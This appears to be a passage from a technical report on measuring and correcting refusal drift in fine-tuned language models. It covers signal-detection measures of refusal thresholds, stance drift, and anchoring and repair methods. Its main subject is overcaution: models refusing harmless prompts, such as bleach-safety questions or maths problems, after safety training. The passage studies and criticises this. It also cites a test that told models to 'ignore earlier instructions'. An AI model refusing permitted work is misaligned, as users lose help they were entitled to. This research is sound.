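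An introspection adapter is a small set of added weights, trained to make a fine-tuned model describe its own learned behaviour. The idea builds on *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained one on hundreds of models with known behaviours. They then gave it to an AI investigator that had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour of each of 56 new models. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

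But the adapter often produces false reports of behaviours, especially when attached to the original model. It could therefore report changes in an anchored model that had not changed. A tester who uses an adapter should also run it on the original model and discount any behaviours reported for both.

Yoshida and colleagues' adapter was right about the direction of change 52% to 73% of the time. In the hardest test, which used models and subjects that were not in its training data, it scored 51.9% on Gemma, compared with 51.0% for always giving the most common answer. A simple classifier that used the model's activations did about as well as the adapter overall.

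To grade the self-reports, Yoshida and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna read the original and fine-tuned models' answers together and write reference reports. According to one report, on cyberattacks, the fine-tuned model refused direct requests for hacking help as consistently as the original, but its refusals were more explicit about the law and possible harm and more often pointed users toward ethical hacking. Reading both sets of answers was enough to find these changes, which a count of refusals would have missed.

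### Searching an anchored model

None of the studies covered here has run an open-ended comparison on an anchored model, so they don't show whether anchors usually change a model's tone or advice. The procedure would need little adaptation, but it requires the original model, the plain fine-tune and the anchored fine-tune. If the anchored arithmetic tutor is compared only with the original, most differences will come from the arithmetic training, and these may hide subtler effects of the anchor. Comparing it with the plain fine-tune as well removes the effects of the arithmetic training. Kaplan uses a similar control when he compares the models trained on harmful advice with one trained on correct advice.

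The search should therefore cover all three pairs. The tester can pool the accepted hypotheses, split them into single tendencies, and measure how often each tendency appears in every model's answers to new prompts. Again, the judge should not be shown which model wrote each answer. The invented results below show how to read the rates.

| Tendency | Original | Plain fine-tune | Anchored model | Interpretation |
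|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out answers in numbered steps | 20% | 70% | 68% | Effect of the task |
| Recommends one option when asked for advice | 40% | 15% | 39% | Lost to the task, restored by the anchor |
| Ends with a warning or moral remark | 12% | 4% | 31% | Restored by the anchor, then pushed past the original |

For any tendency with rates $r_0$, $r_p$ and $r_a$ in the original, the plain fine-tune and the anchored model, the total change splits into two parts:

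$$r_a-r_0=(r_p-r_0)+(r_a-r_p).$$

The first part is the effect of the task, and the second is the effect of adding the anchor to it. For moral remarks, the task lowered the rate by 8 points and the anchor raised it by 27, so the anchored model's rate is 19 points above the original's.

The prompts should include real questions from the tutor's pupils, requests for advice, and borderline prompts that all three models answer. If refusals stay in the sample, the search will probably keep finding them. Removing every prompt that any of the models refuses prevents this, but it also removes some of the most sensitive subjects, so the tester should report how many prompts this excluded. Contested political and moral questions need their own measures of stance.

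Two further comparisons show how much of the result could be chance. The first compares two runs of the original model. Kaplan calls this a null test, and it should produce almost no accepted hypotheses. The second compares two plain fine-tunes trained with different random seeds.

Measuring the tendencies on new prompts guards against chance findings, and Kaplan took the same precaution. In a first run covering seven dispositions, the overall score didn't change, but two dispositions shifted clearly. He then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the new results.

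If the search finds nothing, the tester still needs to know what changes it could have detected. One way to find out is to plant a change of known size. For example, the tester could instruct the original model to end some answers with a moral remark, replace 10% of its normal answers with these, and run the search on the mixture. If the search misses the remarks at 10% but finds them at 20%, then finding nothing in the anchored model is decent evidence against a 20-point rise in moralising, but only weak evidence against a 10-point rise.

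## Telling a lower refusal threshold from a change of values

A model that refuses more often after fine-tuning may have become worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may separate them as well as before but refuse at a lower level of apparent harm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, can distinguish the two using the model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning.

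*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains the theory using airport security. Each X-ray image gives a screener some amount of evidence that a bag contains a banned item. Bags that do contain one give more evidence on average, but the evidence is noisy, so some harmless bags look more suspicious than some bags with banned items. The screener reports an item whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the screener catches more banned items but also stops more innocent passengers.

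For refusals, the evidence is how harmful a request looks to the model. Let $H$ now be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses (not the share it answers, as before) and $F$ the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. If the evidence from each group follows a bell curve and the two curves are equally wide, then

$$d' = z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx1$. Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the two groups. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them is $c$, and a lower $c$ means more refusals. The table shows an invented original model and three ways it could change.

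| Model | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Lower threshold only | 98% | 19% | 2.93 | −0.59 |
| Better discrimination | 98% | 5% | 3.70 | −0.20 |
| Worse discrimination | 90% | 19% | 2.16 | −0.20 |

In the second row, discrimination is unchanged, so refusing 8 percentage points more of the harmful prompts also means refusing 14 points more of the harmless ones. The last two models have the same $c$, although one became safer without refusing more harmless prompts and the other only became less useful. $c$ means little without $d'$ because the midpoint it is measured from moves when the two groups move apart.

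Real models show both patterns. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to text requests that never mentioned one. Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate rose from 76.9% to 92.5% on harmful requests and from 4.5% to 15.6% on harmless ones. Its $d'$ barely changed, from 2.43 to 2.45, so this was almost purely a threshold shift. Pixtral-12B's refusal rate fell from 48.2% to 23.8% on harmful requests but barely moved on harmless ones, so its $d'$ dropped from 1.75 to 1.02.

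If a model refuses every harmful prompt, $z(H)$ is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses the standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. But this makes $z(H)$ depend on the number of prompts. A model that refuses 25 out of 25 harmful prompts gets $z(H)=2.07$, and one that refuses 250 out of 250 gets 2.88. If the original model's attack success rate (ASR) is near zero, $d'$ means little unless the tester uses harder harmful prompts.

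### A rough calculation from published rates

Alssum and colleagues report both kinds of rate for models fine-tuned on school mathematics mixed with some harmful data. The table uses 1 − ASR as $H$.

| Model | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tune | 23.3% | 1.3% | 1.5 | 1.48 |
| Lisa | 98.2% | 18.0% | 3.0 | −0.59 |
| DER | 97.7% | 14.4% | 3.1 | −0.47 |
| LwF | 97.3% | 3.0% | 3.8 | −0.02 |

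Lisa and DER distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about equally well, and Lisa has a slightly lower refusal threshold. The new task seems to affect Lisa's threshold more than its discrimination. Across the three tasks, its refusals of harmless prompts varied almost threefold, but $d'$ stayed between 2.9 and 3.0. LwF scores best, though its ASR may be a copying error. The original model's rates are missing, so its threshold before fine-tuning is unknown.

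The calculation also has problems. ASR is not a refusal rate, because Alssum and colleagues used Llama Guard to judge harm and a different classifier, WildGuard, to count refusals. A harmless but compliant reply therefore counts here as a refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different benchmarks, and $d'$ depends on how hard the prompts are to separate. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that their estimates changed when they used different subsets of prompts, so $d'$ can safely be compared only between models that answered the same prompts.

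The equal-variance assumption may matter most. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) gives an example from visual detection in which the evidence varies 1.5 times as much when a target is present as when it is absent. The true sensitivity is 1.18, but the calculated $d'$ is 1.33 with a strict standard for reporting a target and 0.67 with a lenient one. If harmful prompts likewise varied more than harmless ones, a model that had only lowered its refusal threshold would seem to have become worse at telling them apart.

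The opposite inequality could explain much of the table above. If the evidence from harmful prompts varied a little less than half as much as the evidence from harmless ones, a single level of discrimination would produce the rates for both the plain fine-tune and Lisa, and would predict DER's $H$ to within 2 points. The apparent doubling of $d'$ would then reflect only a change of threshold. LwF would still be an exception, because the same curve predicts that a model with its $F$ would refuse only about half of harmful prompts.

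One pair of rates can't show which curve is right. With several pairs from the same model at different thresholds, a tester can estimate $\sigma$, the spread of the harmful group relative to the harmless one, and use

$$d_a=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu$ is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations of the harmless group. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two conditions differed only in threshold. The common measures, $d'$ included, often showed a false difference in sensitivity, while $d_a$ mostly avoided this.

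Varying the system prompt is an easy way to get the extra pairs. A tester can run the original and anchored models under several stricter and looser prompts and plot $z(H)$ against $z(F)$. If both models' points fall along the same line, the anchor has mainly moved the threshold. If the anchored model's points fall along a higher line, that model discriminates better. The prompts may themselves affect discrimination slightly, so both models need the same set.

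### A change in which subjects the model refuses

A lower threshold should raise refusals on every subject, so it can't make a model refuse more questions about medicines and fewer about elections. If refusals rise in one category and fall in another, and the same thing happens on new prompts, something other than a single threshold has changed.

The same shift in threshold can change refusal rates by different amounts, depending on where they started. Suppose the original model refuses 50% of borderline prompts about drugs and 2% of those about elections, and the threshold falls by 0.77 standard deviations, as in the invented example. Refusals rise by 28 points to 78% for drugs, but by only 8 points to 10% for elections. Comparing changes in $z$ avoids this problem, because the change is 0.77 for both. If refusals about elections had risen to 30% instead, the change in $z$ would be 1.53,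 about twice the change for drugs, which would suggest that the model had become especially cautious about elections. Different starting rates could also explain some of the unevenness that Qi and colleagues found across harm categories.

The categories also need a similar mix of mild and serious requests. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) has a useful design, with ten topics, five levels of harm within each, and two paraphrases of every request. Its 30 base requests per topic are enough to find large changes but not small ones. A tester can estimate a confidence interval for the gap between two categories by resampling the prompts in each category many times, keeping both models' answers to a prompt together. Zhang and colleagues did this for thresholds in their blank-image study.

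### A change in stance

To track the positions that a model takes when it does answer, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, define a model's value on a topic $T$ as the average probability that its answers support the topic, stay neutral or oppose it:

$$v_s(T)=\frac{1}{5n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{5}P_{ij}(s).$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions on the topic, and $P_{ij}(s)$ is the probability that the model's $j$-th answer to question $i$ takes stance $s$. For each of 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, Bhatia and colleagues chose 50 questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability of each stance. In a check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

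Drift magnitude is how much the probability of one stance differs between two versions of a model. If the probability of support for a topic goes from 0.20 to 0.45, the drift is 0.25. Bhatia and colleagues measured it across stages of training, but it would work equally well for comparing an original model with its anchored version. The table gives their results on immigration for some runs.

| Training stage | Data | Drift |
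|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3-3B | WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) | Neutral +0.38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3-3B | Alpaca (synthetic instructions) | Support +0.15 |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback (ordinary preference data) | Support +0.11 (PPO), +0.02 (DPO), +0.18 (SimPO) |
| Preference training of Llama-3-3B | Synthetic pairs that favour supportive answers | Support 0.00 (PPO), +0.53 (DPO), +0.15 (SimPO) |

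Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stances and that preference training methods such as PPO, DPO and SimPO barely move them when the data is ordinary, because the preferred and rejected answers in such data usually take similar positions. "Barely" is a little strong, since the drift under SimPO was larger than the drift from supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, and it reached 0.27 on climate change. The clearer result is that supervised fine-tuning works quickly, with the shift toward neutrality on WildChat nearly complete after 9% of the training steps.

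Task fine-tuning is usually supervised, and supervised training moved stances most in these experiments. However, the experiments started with pretrained models that had no settled stances, and arithmetic problems contain few opinions. PPO probably moved stances so little because it includes a KL penalty toward the starting model, and the drift grew when Bhatia and colleagues weakened that penalty. A KL penalty might therefore preserve stances too, but their training prompts covered the same topics as the test, and an arithmetic tutor's would not.

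Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat made models neutral because the chatbot that wrote its answers often gave neutral, refusal-like replies. A model that has become more cautious could therefore appear to have moderated its politics. Refusals need their own label, but dropping them from the comparison causes a different problem. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes how common measures of bias filter out refusals and score only the remaining answers. For example, suppose the original model answers 100 questions about immigration, with 20 answers in support, 60 neutral and 20 opposed. The anchored model gives the same answers, except that it refuses 15 of the questions on which the original was opposed. The share of its answers in support rises from 20% to 24%, and the share opposed falls from 20% to 6%, even though none of the answers it gave changed stance. Comparing only the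 questions that both models answered avoids this.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three pretrained models on answers to American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% across the training mixtures and measured how often each model's answers matched each group's.

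On reworded versions of the trained questions, the models gave the majority opinion more often than it appeared in the training data. For example, a model trained on a 70% majority would side with that group more than 70% of the time. This happened with all five sequences of training methods, though less when the model reasoned before answering. Preferences on survey questions not covered in training moved in the same direction, but less. Further supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture could remove a preference, but DPO on balanced data left most of it in place.

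Liu and colleagues also found that two models with the same measured preference can differ in how easily a prompt reverses it. They took models that favored Democrats after two stages of training and told them to ignore earlier instructions and pick the Republican answer. Models that had been neutral after the first stage changed their answers on 39% of questions, compared with 14% for models that had already favored Democrats. An anchored model could match the original model's stances in an ordinary test but change them more easily under pressure.

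Preferences also passed between models through data that contained no opinions. Liu and colleagues trained small student models on a larger teacher model's answers to mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions. When teachers had opposite preferences, their students shifted toward those preferences in every combination tested. If the arithmetic tutor's worked answers or stored refusals come from another model, the tutor could pick up some of that model's preferences. If the preferences come from the worked answers, the plain fine-tune will share them, so only a comparison with the original model would reveal them.

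### Does a lower threshold count as a change of values?

If a model's values are just its stable dispositions, any lasting change in when it refuses is a change of values by definition. There is also a better argument than the definition. A threshold embodies a trade-off between two kinds of error. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $C_H$ the cost of a harmful answer and $C_F$ the cost of a needless refusal. Under the equal-variance model, the threshold that minimises the expected cost satisfies

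$$c\,d'=\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_H}\right).$$

In the invented example, lowering the threshold changes $c\,d'$ from 0.53 to −1.73. An ideal decision-maker would make that shift if harmful answers became about ten times as bad relative to needless refusals. Giving more weight to one kind of harm is close to what people usually mean by a change of values.

But the formula fits a change of belief equally well, because the same shift would be right if the odds that a request is harmful had risen tenfold. Or the model may only have become more likely to begin a response with "I cannot", without weighing anything. The formula would then describe its behaviour but not explain it.

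The blank image makes this last possibility hard to dismiss. By the same formula, it made Gemma-3-12B refuse as though harmful answers had become about five times as bad, yet a blank image is no reason to treat harm as worse. The threshold moved clearly in 17 of Zhang and colleagues' 22 model settings, toward more refusals in ten and fewer in seven. System prompts also move the threshold easily. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that all 13 of their models had a lower threshold when the system prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering, while the effects on discrimination were smaller and less consistent.

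Those shifts disappear when the image or prompt is removed, whereas the effects of fine-tuning last. But a habit of refusing can last too, so persistence alone doesn't show that the model's values changed. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 on refusals and everyday instructions, it began refusing half of all school mathematics problems. Greater concern about harm can't explain that, because the problems contain nothing harmful.

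Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show how to separate a change in judgement from a preference for certain words. They asked models whether it was wise to use a particular tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They steered each of four models toward acting, then fine-tuned an unsteered copy to imitate the steered one. The copies' thresholds moved toward acting, clearly in three cases and marginally in the fourth, with no significant change in sensitivity. When they reversed the question so that "No" meant acting, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the shift reversed too. The copies had therefore largely learned to favour the word "Yes", but that preference did not explain the whole shift. On tests without a yes-or-no answer, both models they checked moved further toward acting than copies trained only to prefer "Yes".

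A similar test would work for refusals. The tester can ask both models whether an assistant should answer a given question and, separately, whether it should decline. Suppose the anchored model refuses the question about bleach and ammonia. If both of its replies favour answering, as the original model's do, probably only its habit of response has changed. If both favour declining, its judgement of the question has changed too.

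Consistency across ordinary rewordings and tasks matters for the same reason. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that Llama-2-13B refused 74% of requests to rate how offensive a text was when the prompt didn't insist on an answer. Changes of wording made little difference on a logical inference task. A shift that appears in only one format may therefore be caused by the format rather than by a change in values. A real change in how a model treats dangerous chemicals should also affect how it translates a safety leaflet, marks a pupil's answer about bleach, or advises a parent on storing bleach.

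The most informative evidence comes from questions that both models answer. If the anchored model adds more warnings, recommends more cautious options and takes different positions on related issues, a habit of refusing can't explain the whole change. Testers can also force both models to begin with the same neutral words. If the difference then disappears, it was probably confined to the opening of the response.

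None of the tests of anchoring methods covered here includes these checks. From refusal rates alone, a tester can conclude at most that the model has a lower threshold, and only with rates for both harmful and harmless prompts. The habit explanation should be the starting assumption for most anchors, because they train on stock refusals or constrain particular words. It is weaker when an anchor uses varied answers from another model, since Liu and colleagues found that even answers to mathematics problems can transmit preferences.

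## Correcting the anchor or declaring the change

Suppose an audit shows that the anchored arithmetic tutor refuses 12% of borderline prompts, while the original refused 7%. The developer can change the training to bring the tutor back to about 7%, or keep the 12% and announce it as a new policy. Training that only aims to lower over-refusal could overshoot to 2%, which is as far from the original rate as 12% is.

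The correction that takes the least work is to weaken the anchor, which requires one more training run. But the stored refusals affect how the model responds to both harmful and borderline prompts, so weakening them may also bring back harmful answers. The other options try to separate the effects on the two kinds of prompt.

### Anchoring the harmless answers too

Most anchors leave out harmless prompts. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, include them by using a different loss for each kind of prompt. If $\mathcal{B}_h$ holds harmful prompts with refusals and $\mathcal{B}_b$ holds harmless prompts with answers, their training minimises a weighted sum of

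$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{B}_h}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{B}_b}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The first term is ordinary replay. The second is a KL penalty toward the original model, so it resists both increases and decreases in refusals of harmless prompts.

They wanted to change Qwen3-8B so that it would refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other political questions. Training on refusals alone raised its refusal rate on the targeted requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also raised the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 2% to 74%, although most of those prompts are unrelated to politics.

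Adding harmless data helped, and the source of the answers mattered. In a separate comparison, the model refused 15.2% of the XSTest prompts when the harmless answers came from a public dataset and 5.2% when they were the model's own. Both runs used the original model's probabilities as the target and differed only in the text used to compare the two models. A KL penalty may therefore work better on text that the model would have written itself. However, the second run also checked the answers for refusals, which may explain part of the difference.

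The most useful harmless prompts closely resembled the harmful ones, which agrees with what Xue and colleagues found for matched wording. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless prompts, each written as the counterpart of a harmful one on the same subject. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The second drop is small, but a developer with a 2-point margin on harmful requests couldn't ignore it.

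This recipe doesn't restore a model's original behavior. Even a 5.2% refusal rate is above Qwen3-8B's initial 2%, and the first term keeps pushing refusals of harmful prompts toward 100%. A developer who wants only preservation can apply the KL term to the harmful prompts too, so that the original model is the target for both harmful and harmless prompts. The extra requirements are a set of harmless prompts, the original model's answers to them, and a second pass through the network for each training example.

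Both terms are averages, and an average can hide flips. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set limits on each example instead. For a refusal text $y_r$, they require

$$p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\ge\varepsilon_U\ \text{ on every unsafe prompt},\qquad p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\le\varepsilon_H\ \text{ on every safe one}.$$

Each training example has its own penalty weight, which grows while the model violates that example's limit. Examples where the model already stays within the limit get little or no weight.

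In the safety experiment, the average violation among the worst 5% of test prompts was 0.09, compared with 0.31 when the limits applied only on average. The model refused all of the unsafe test prompts and lost 5% of its win rate on a test of helpfulness. Methods with average limits lost 9% to reach the same refusal rate. But the reference model for the KL term was helpful and unsafe, so the experiment shows how to add refusals with little loss of helpfulness but doesn't show how to preserve refusals a model already has.

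For preservation, the limits for each prompt could be the original model's refusal probability plus or minus a margin. Hounie and colleagues didn't test that version, but they do offer a way to relax individual limits in exchange for a penalty, which would help with prompts wrongly labeled "harmless." A limit on a particular refusal text would still not stop a model from declining in other words.

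### Using the original's own answers

*THINKSAFE*, by Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), gives a precise reason to prefer own-output targets. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the probability that the original's response to $x$ passes a safety filter, and let $p_0^+$ be the original's distribution restricted to the responses that pass. For any target distribution $r$ that contains only passing responses,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_0)=-\log\alpha(x)+D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_0^+).$$

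The second term is zero only when $r=p_0^+$. So sampling from the original model and discarding the failures gives the closest acceptable target, and answers from any other source are further away unless they have the same distribution.

The closest acceptable target can be far from the original model. The first term is 0.11 if 90% of the original model's responses pass the filter, but 2.3 if only 10% do. Nearly all responses to harmless prompts pass a safety filter, including needless refusals, so the filtered target is almost identical to the original model on those prompts.

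The ThinkSafe method deliberately departs from this target. Before sampling a model's response to a harmful prompt, it tells the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. It then filters the responses and trains the model on the remaining ones without that instruction. Lee and colleagues also report results for the original models, so the table can show the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the models refused before and after training. SafeChain and STAR-1 train on a larger model's responses, while DirectRefusal trains on existing refusals with a fixed line of reasoning.

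| Model | Original | ThinkSafe | SafeChain | STAR-1 | DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 10.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 6.8% | 37.6% |

ThinkSafe's largest rise is 2 points, or five prompts out of 250. SafeChain also stayed close to the original, so external answers don't always cause over-refusal. But SafeChain raised the largest model's rate of harmful responses on one benchmark from 4.5% to 39.0%. Small differences in this table mean little, since the unmodified Qwen3-8B scores 0.4% here, while López-Ávila and colleagues measured 2.0% for the same model.

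On harmful prompts ThinkSafe is a deliberate change. It cut Qwen3-8B's harmful responses on HarmBench from 35.1% to 9.1%. When Lee and colleagues dropped the instruction to refuse and only filtered the model's responses, the average of its harm and over-refusal rates barely moved, from 19.6% to 21.3%. They count this as a failure, but someone trying to preserve a model would be fairly pleased with it. (They kept a prompt only if five sampled responses were all safe, which favours prompts that the model already handled well.)

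*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) applies own-output replay to task fine-tuning for developers who don't have the original safety data. The model writes safety-related questions and answers them. Software removes duplicates, nonsense and off-topic questions, and a guard model flags unsafe answers. The developer can exclude the flagged examples or revise them into refusals, then mix the result into the task data at one example in ten.

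That choice decides whether the method preserves the model or changes it. Averaged over five tasks, Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 6.3% of test prompts after plain fine-tuning, 5.0% with the flagged examples excluded and 0.6% with them revised. On one of the four benchmarks, the original model's rate was 10.5%. Plain fine-tuning on school mathematics raised it to 22.9%, and replay with revised answers brought it below 1%. Fang and colleagues say the method preserves alignment and can also surpass the original model's, but it can't have done both on that benchmark.

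Replay without revision may have come closer to preserving the original model. After the same mathematics training, the average over the four benchmarks was 9.2% with no replay, 6.4% with raw replay and 4.5% with replay that excluded the flagged examples. If the benchmarks count equally, the 12-point rise on one of them adds 3 points to the no-replay average, so the original model's average would be roughly 6% or lower. This rough estimate suggests that the model's unedited answers worked fairly well as a preservation anchor.

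Revision could also add needless refusals. One failure that Fang and colleagues describe is Llama 3 agreeing to write a vivid murder scene for a crime novel, though many publishers would consider the request normal. Their main results cover harm and task accuracy, so they don't show how often the revised data made the model refuse such requests.

When Fang and colleagues increased the replayed share from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's harm rate on that benchmark rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. They attribute this to noise in the extra data. Another possible reason is that flagged answers were scarce, so the larger sample contained proportionally fewer revised refusals and more of the model's ordinary behaviour. If so, the rise is partly a return toward the original model's 10.5%.

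### Limiting side effects during training

A developer may instead need to add safety training after the task, for example because the tutor started answering harmful requests. The problem is then to keep this second update from damaging everything else. Sun and colleagues propose a projection for this, called OGPSA. They compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each of a few small sets of general examples. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$,

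$$L_i(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx L_i(\theta)+\langle g_i,\Delta\theta\rangle,$$

so the loss on set $i$ stays the same, to first order, if the change is perpendicular to $g_i$. OGPSA turns these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$, and removes their directions from the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g=g_{\text{safe}}-UU^\top g_{\text{safe}}.$$

If the safety gradient is $(3,4)$ and the only protected direction is $(1,0)$, OGPSA moves the model along $(0,4)$. A-GEM, the one-sided projection described earlier, would leave $(3,4)$ unchanged if the step lowered the protected loss. OGPSA is a two-sided constraint because it removes the overlap whether the step raises or lowers that loss.

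Preference training on refusals lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on an instruction-following test from 67.3 to 41.2, but only to 63.8 when the OGPSA projection was used. The model's score on a test of short factual questions fell from 1.9 to 0.3 without the projection and rose from 1.9 to 3.1 with it, so behaviour can still drift over a full training run even with the projection. In a timing test, supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 replayed general examples.

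These results don't measure over-refusal, because Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest and did not choose their general examples to resemble harmful requests. To use OGPSA against overshoot, a developer would also have to protect the model's behavior on borderline prompts. The gradient of the refusal probability on those prompts would be a better choice for this than the gradient of the loss on the original model's own unfiltered answers. The latter averages zero at the original model, so it gives no direction to protect.

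Choosing the task data more carefully can reduce the need for an anchor in the first place. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, start with a large pool of training examples and a reference set of prompts on which the model should not change. They look for the weight change that most improves the task within a fixed budget $\rho$ for drift:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\;-g^\top\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta\le\rho,\quad \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\le\epsilon.$$

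Here $g$ is the gradient of the task loss and $F$ is the Fisher information on the reference prompts, the same quantity that elastic weight consolidation uses. When both limits bind, the best change is proportional to $-(F+\alpha I)^{-1}g$, where $\alpha$ depends on the two limits. If two directions help the task equally but have $F$ values of 25 and 1, then with $\alpha=1$ the method moves 13 times as far along the second. It then picks the training examples whose combined gradients come closest to the best change.

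The theory also uses drift to bound the change in refusals. By a standard inequality, the average change in refusal probability on the reference prompts is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the average KL divergence between the two models' whole responses. To guarantee a change of no more than 2 percentage points, $D$ must be at most 0.0008. This limit is extremely strict, and a model can exceed it without refusing more often, so it can't replace counting flips.

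In a medical test with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the selected examples improved accuracy on the target questions by 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 for other ways of selecting data. Accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness fell by 3.8 points, compared with 6.2 to 8.3. The method therefore reduced the loss of truthfulness but improved the task less, and it didn't return the model to its original state. The main experiments don't test refusals. Jung and colleagues warn that using a reference set that leaves out some behaviour will underestimate the drift, so the set has to include borderline prompts.

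### Repairing the model afterwards

If retraining is too expensive, the developer can try to remove the extra refusals from the finished model. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, do this by fine-tuning a single layer. They first compute a refusal direction $R$, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. For a harmless or borderline prompt with activation $a$, the training target is

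$$a-\kappa\,\frac{R\cdot a}{\lVert R\rVert^2}\,R,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength. For a harmful prompt the minus becomes a plus. A prompt that lies further along the refusal direction therefore gets a larger correction. When they tried the same shift for every prompt, the model began to produce nonsense.

The repair took four minutes on one GPU. Averaged over five benchmarks, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 90.7% of borderline prompts afterward, up from 61.5%, and its refusal rate on plainly harmful requests fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%. Gemma-7B improved less on borderline prompts, from 71.8% to 77.0%, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 1.5 points.

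This is a good way to make an over-cautious model more useful, but it doesn't target the original model. The software recomputes the target from the current model at every step, so training has no fixed endpoint. If an anchor had lowered Llama 2's answer rate from 61.5% to 50%, the same repair might well raise it past 61.5% toward 90%. A developer who wants to restore the original could use its activations as targets, or try several repair strengths and keep the one that brings the model closest to the original on new prompts. Dabas and colleagues didn't test either approach.

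### When the original is the wrong target

Returning to the original model makes sense only if its behavior is worth keeping, and sometimes it isn't. The unmodified Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 35% of HarmBench's prompts. The unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat answered only 29% of the hard borderline prompts in OR-Bench. An anchor that preserved either rate would preserve a fault. A new use can also call for new rules. López-Ávila and colleagues give the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant, which might share a model but need different limits on political requests.

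These are good arguments for particular changes, but overshoot is rarely a change anyone would have argued for. A school publisher may have sound reasons to stop its tutor from giving instructions for dangerous mixtures. Those reasons don't justify refusing to explain why mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous, and they may support explaining it. López-Ávila and colleagues set out to block political manipulation, but their refusal-only training produced a model that refused three quarters of XSTest's harmless prompts.

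Extra caution needs its own justification and the approval of whoever is responsible for the product. Because reasons are easy to invent once the results are in, it helps to ask whether the developer would have requested the change if the anchor hadn't produced it. If so, the developer can usually get a better result by training for it directly, with examples on both sides of the new boundary.

López-Ávila and colleagues call the line between persuasion and legitimate information a "normative deployment choice" and conclude that policies that draw this line should be transparent and accountable. Labelling a prompt "harmless" also involves a choice. Dabas and colleagues point out that a discussion of chemical safety may be routine for a specialist and worrying for a layperson, and that benchmark authors disagree about such cases. A developer who reports a change in refusals should therefore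 report who labelled the prompts and by what rule.

The report can be short. For the tutor, it might read: "This version refuses 12% of our borderline test questions, up from 7%. Most of the new refusals concern household chemicals. We accepted this because most of our users are under 14." The report belongs in the release notes or the system card, the document that developers publish to describe a model's testing and risks. Developers should also report there any repair that leaves the model less cautious than the original.

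### An acceptance checklist and a worked decision

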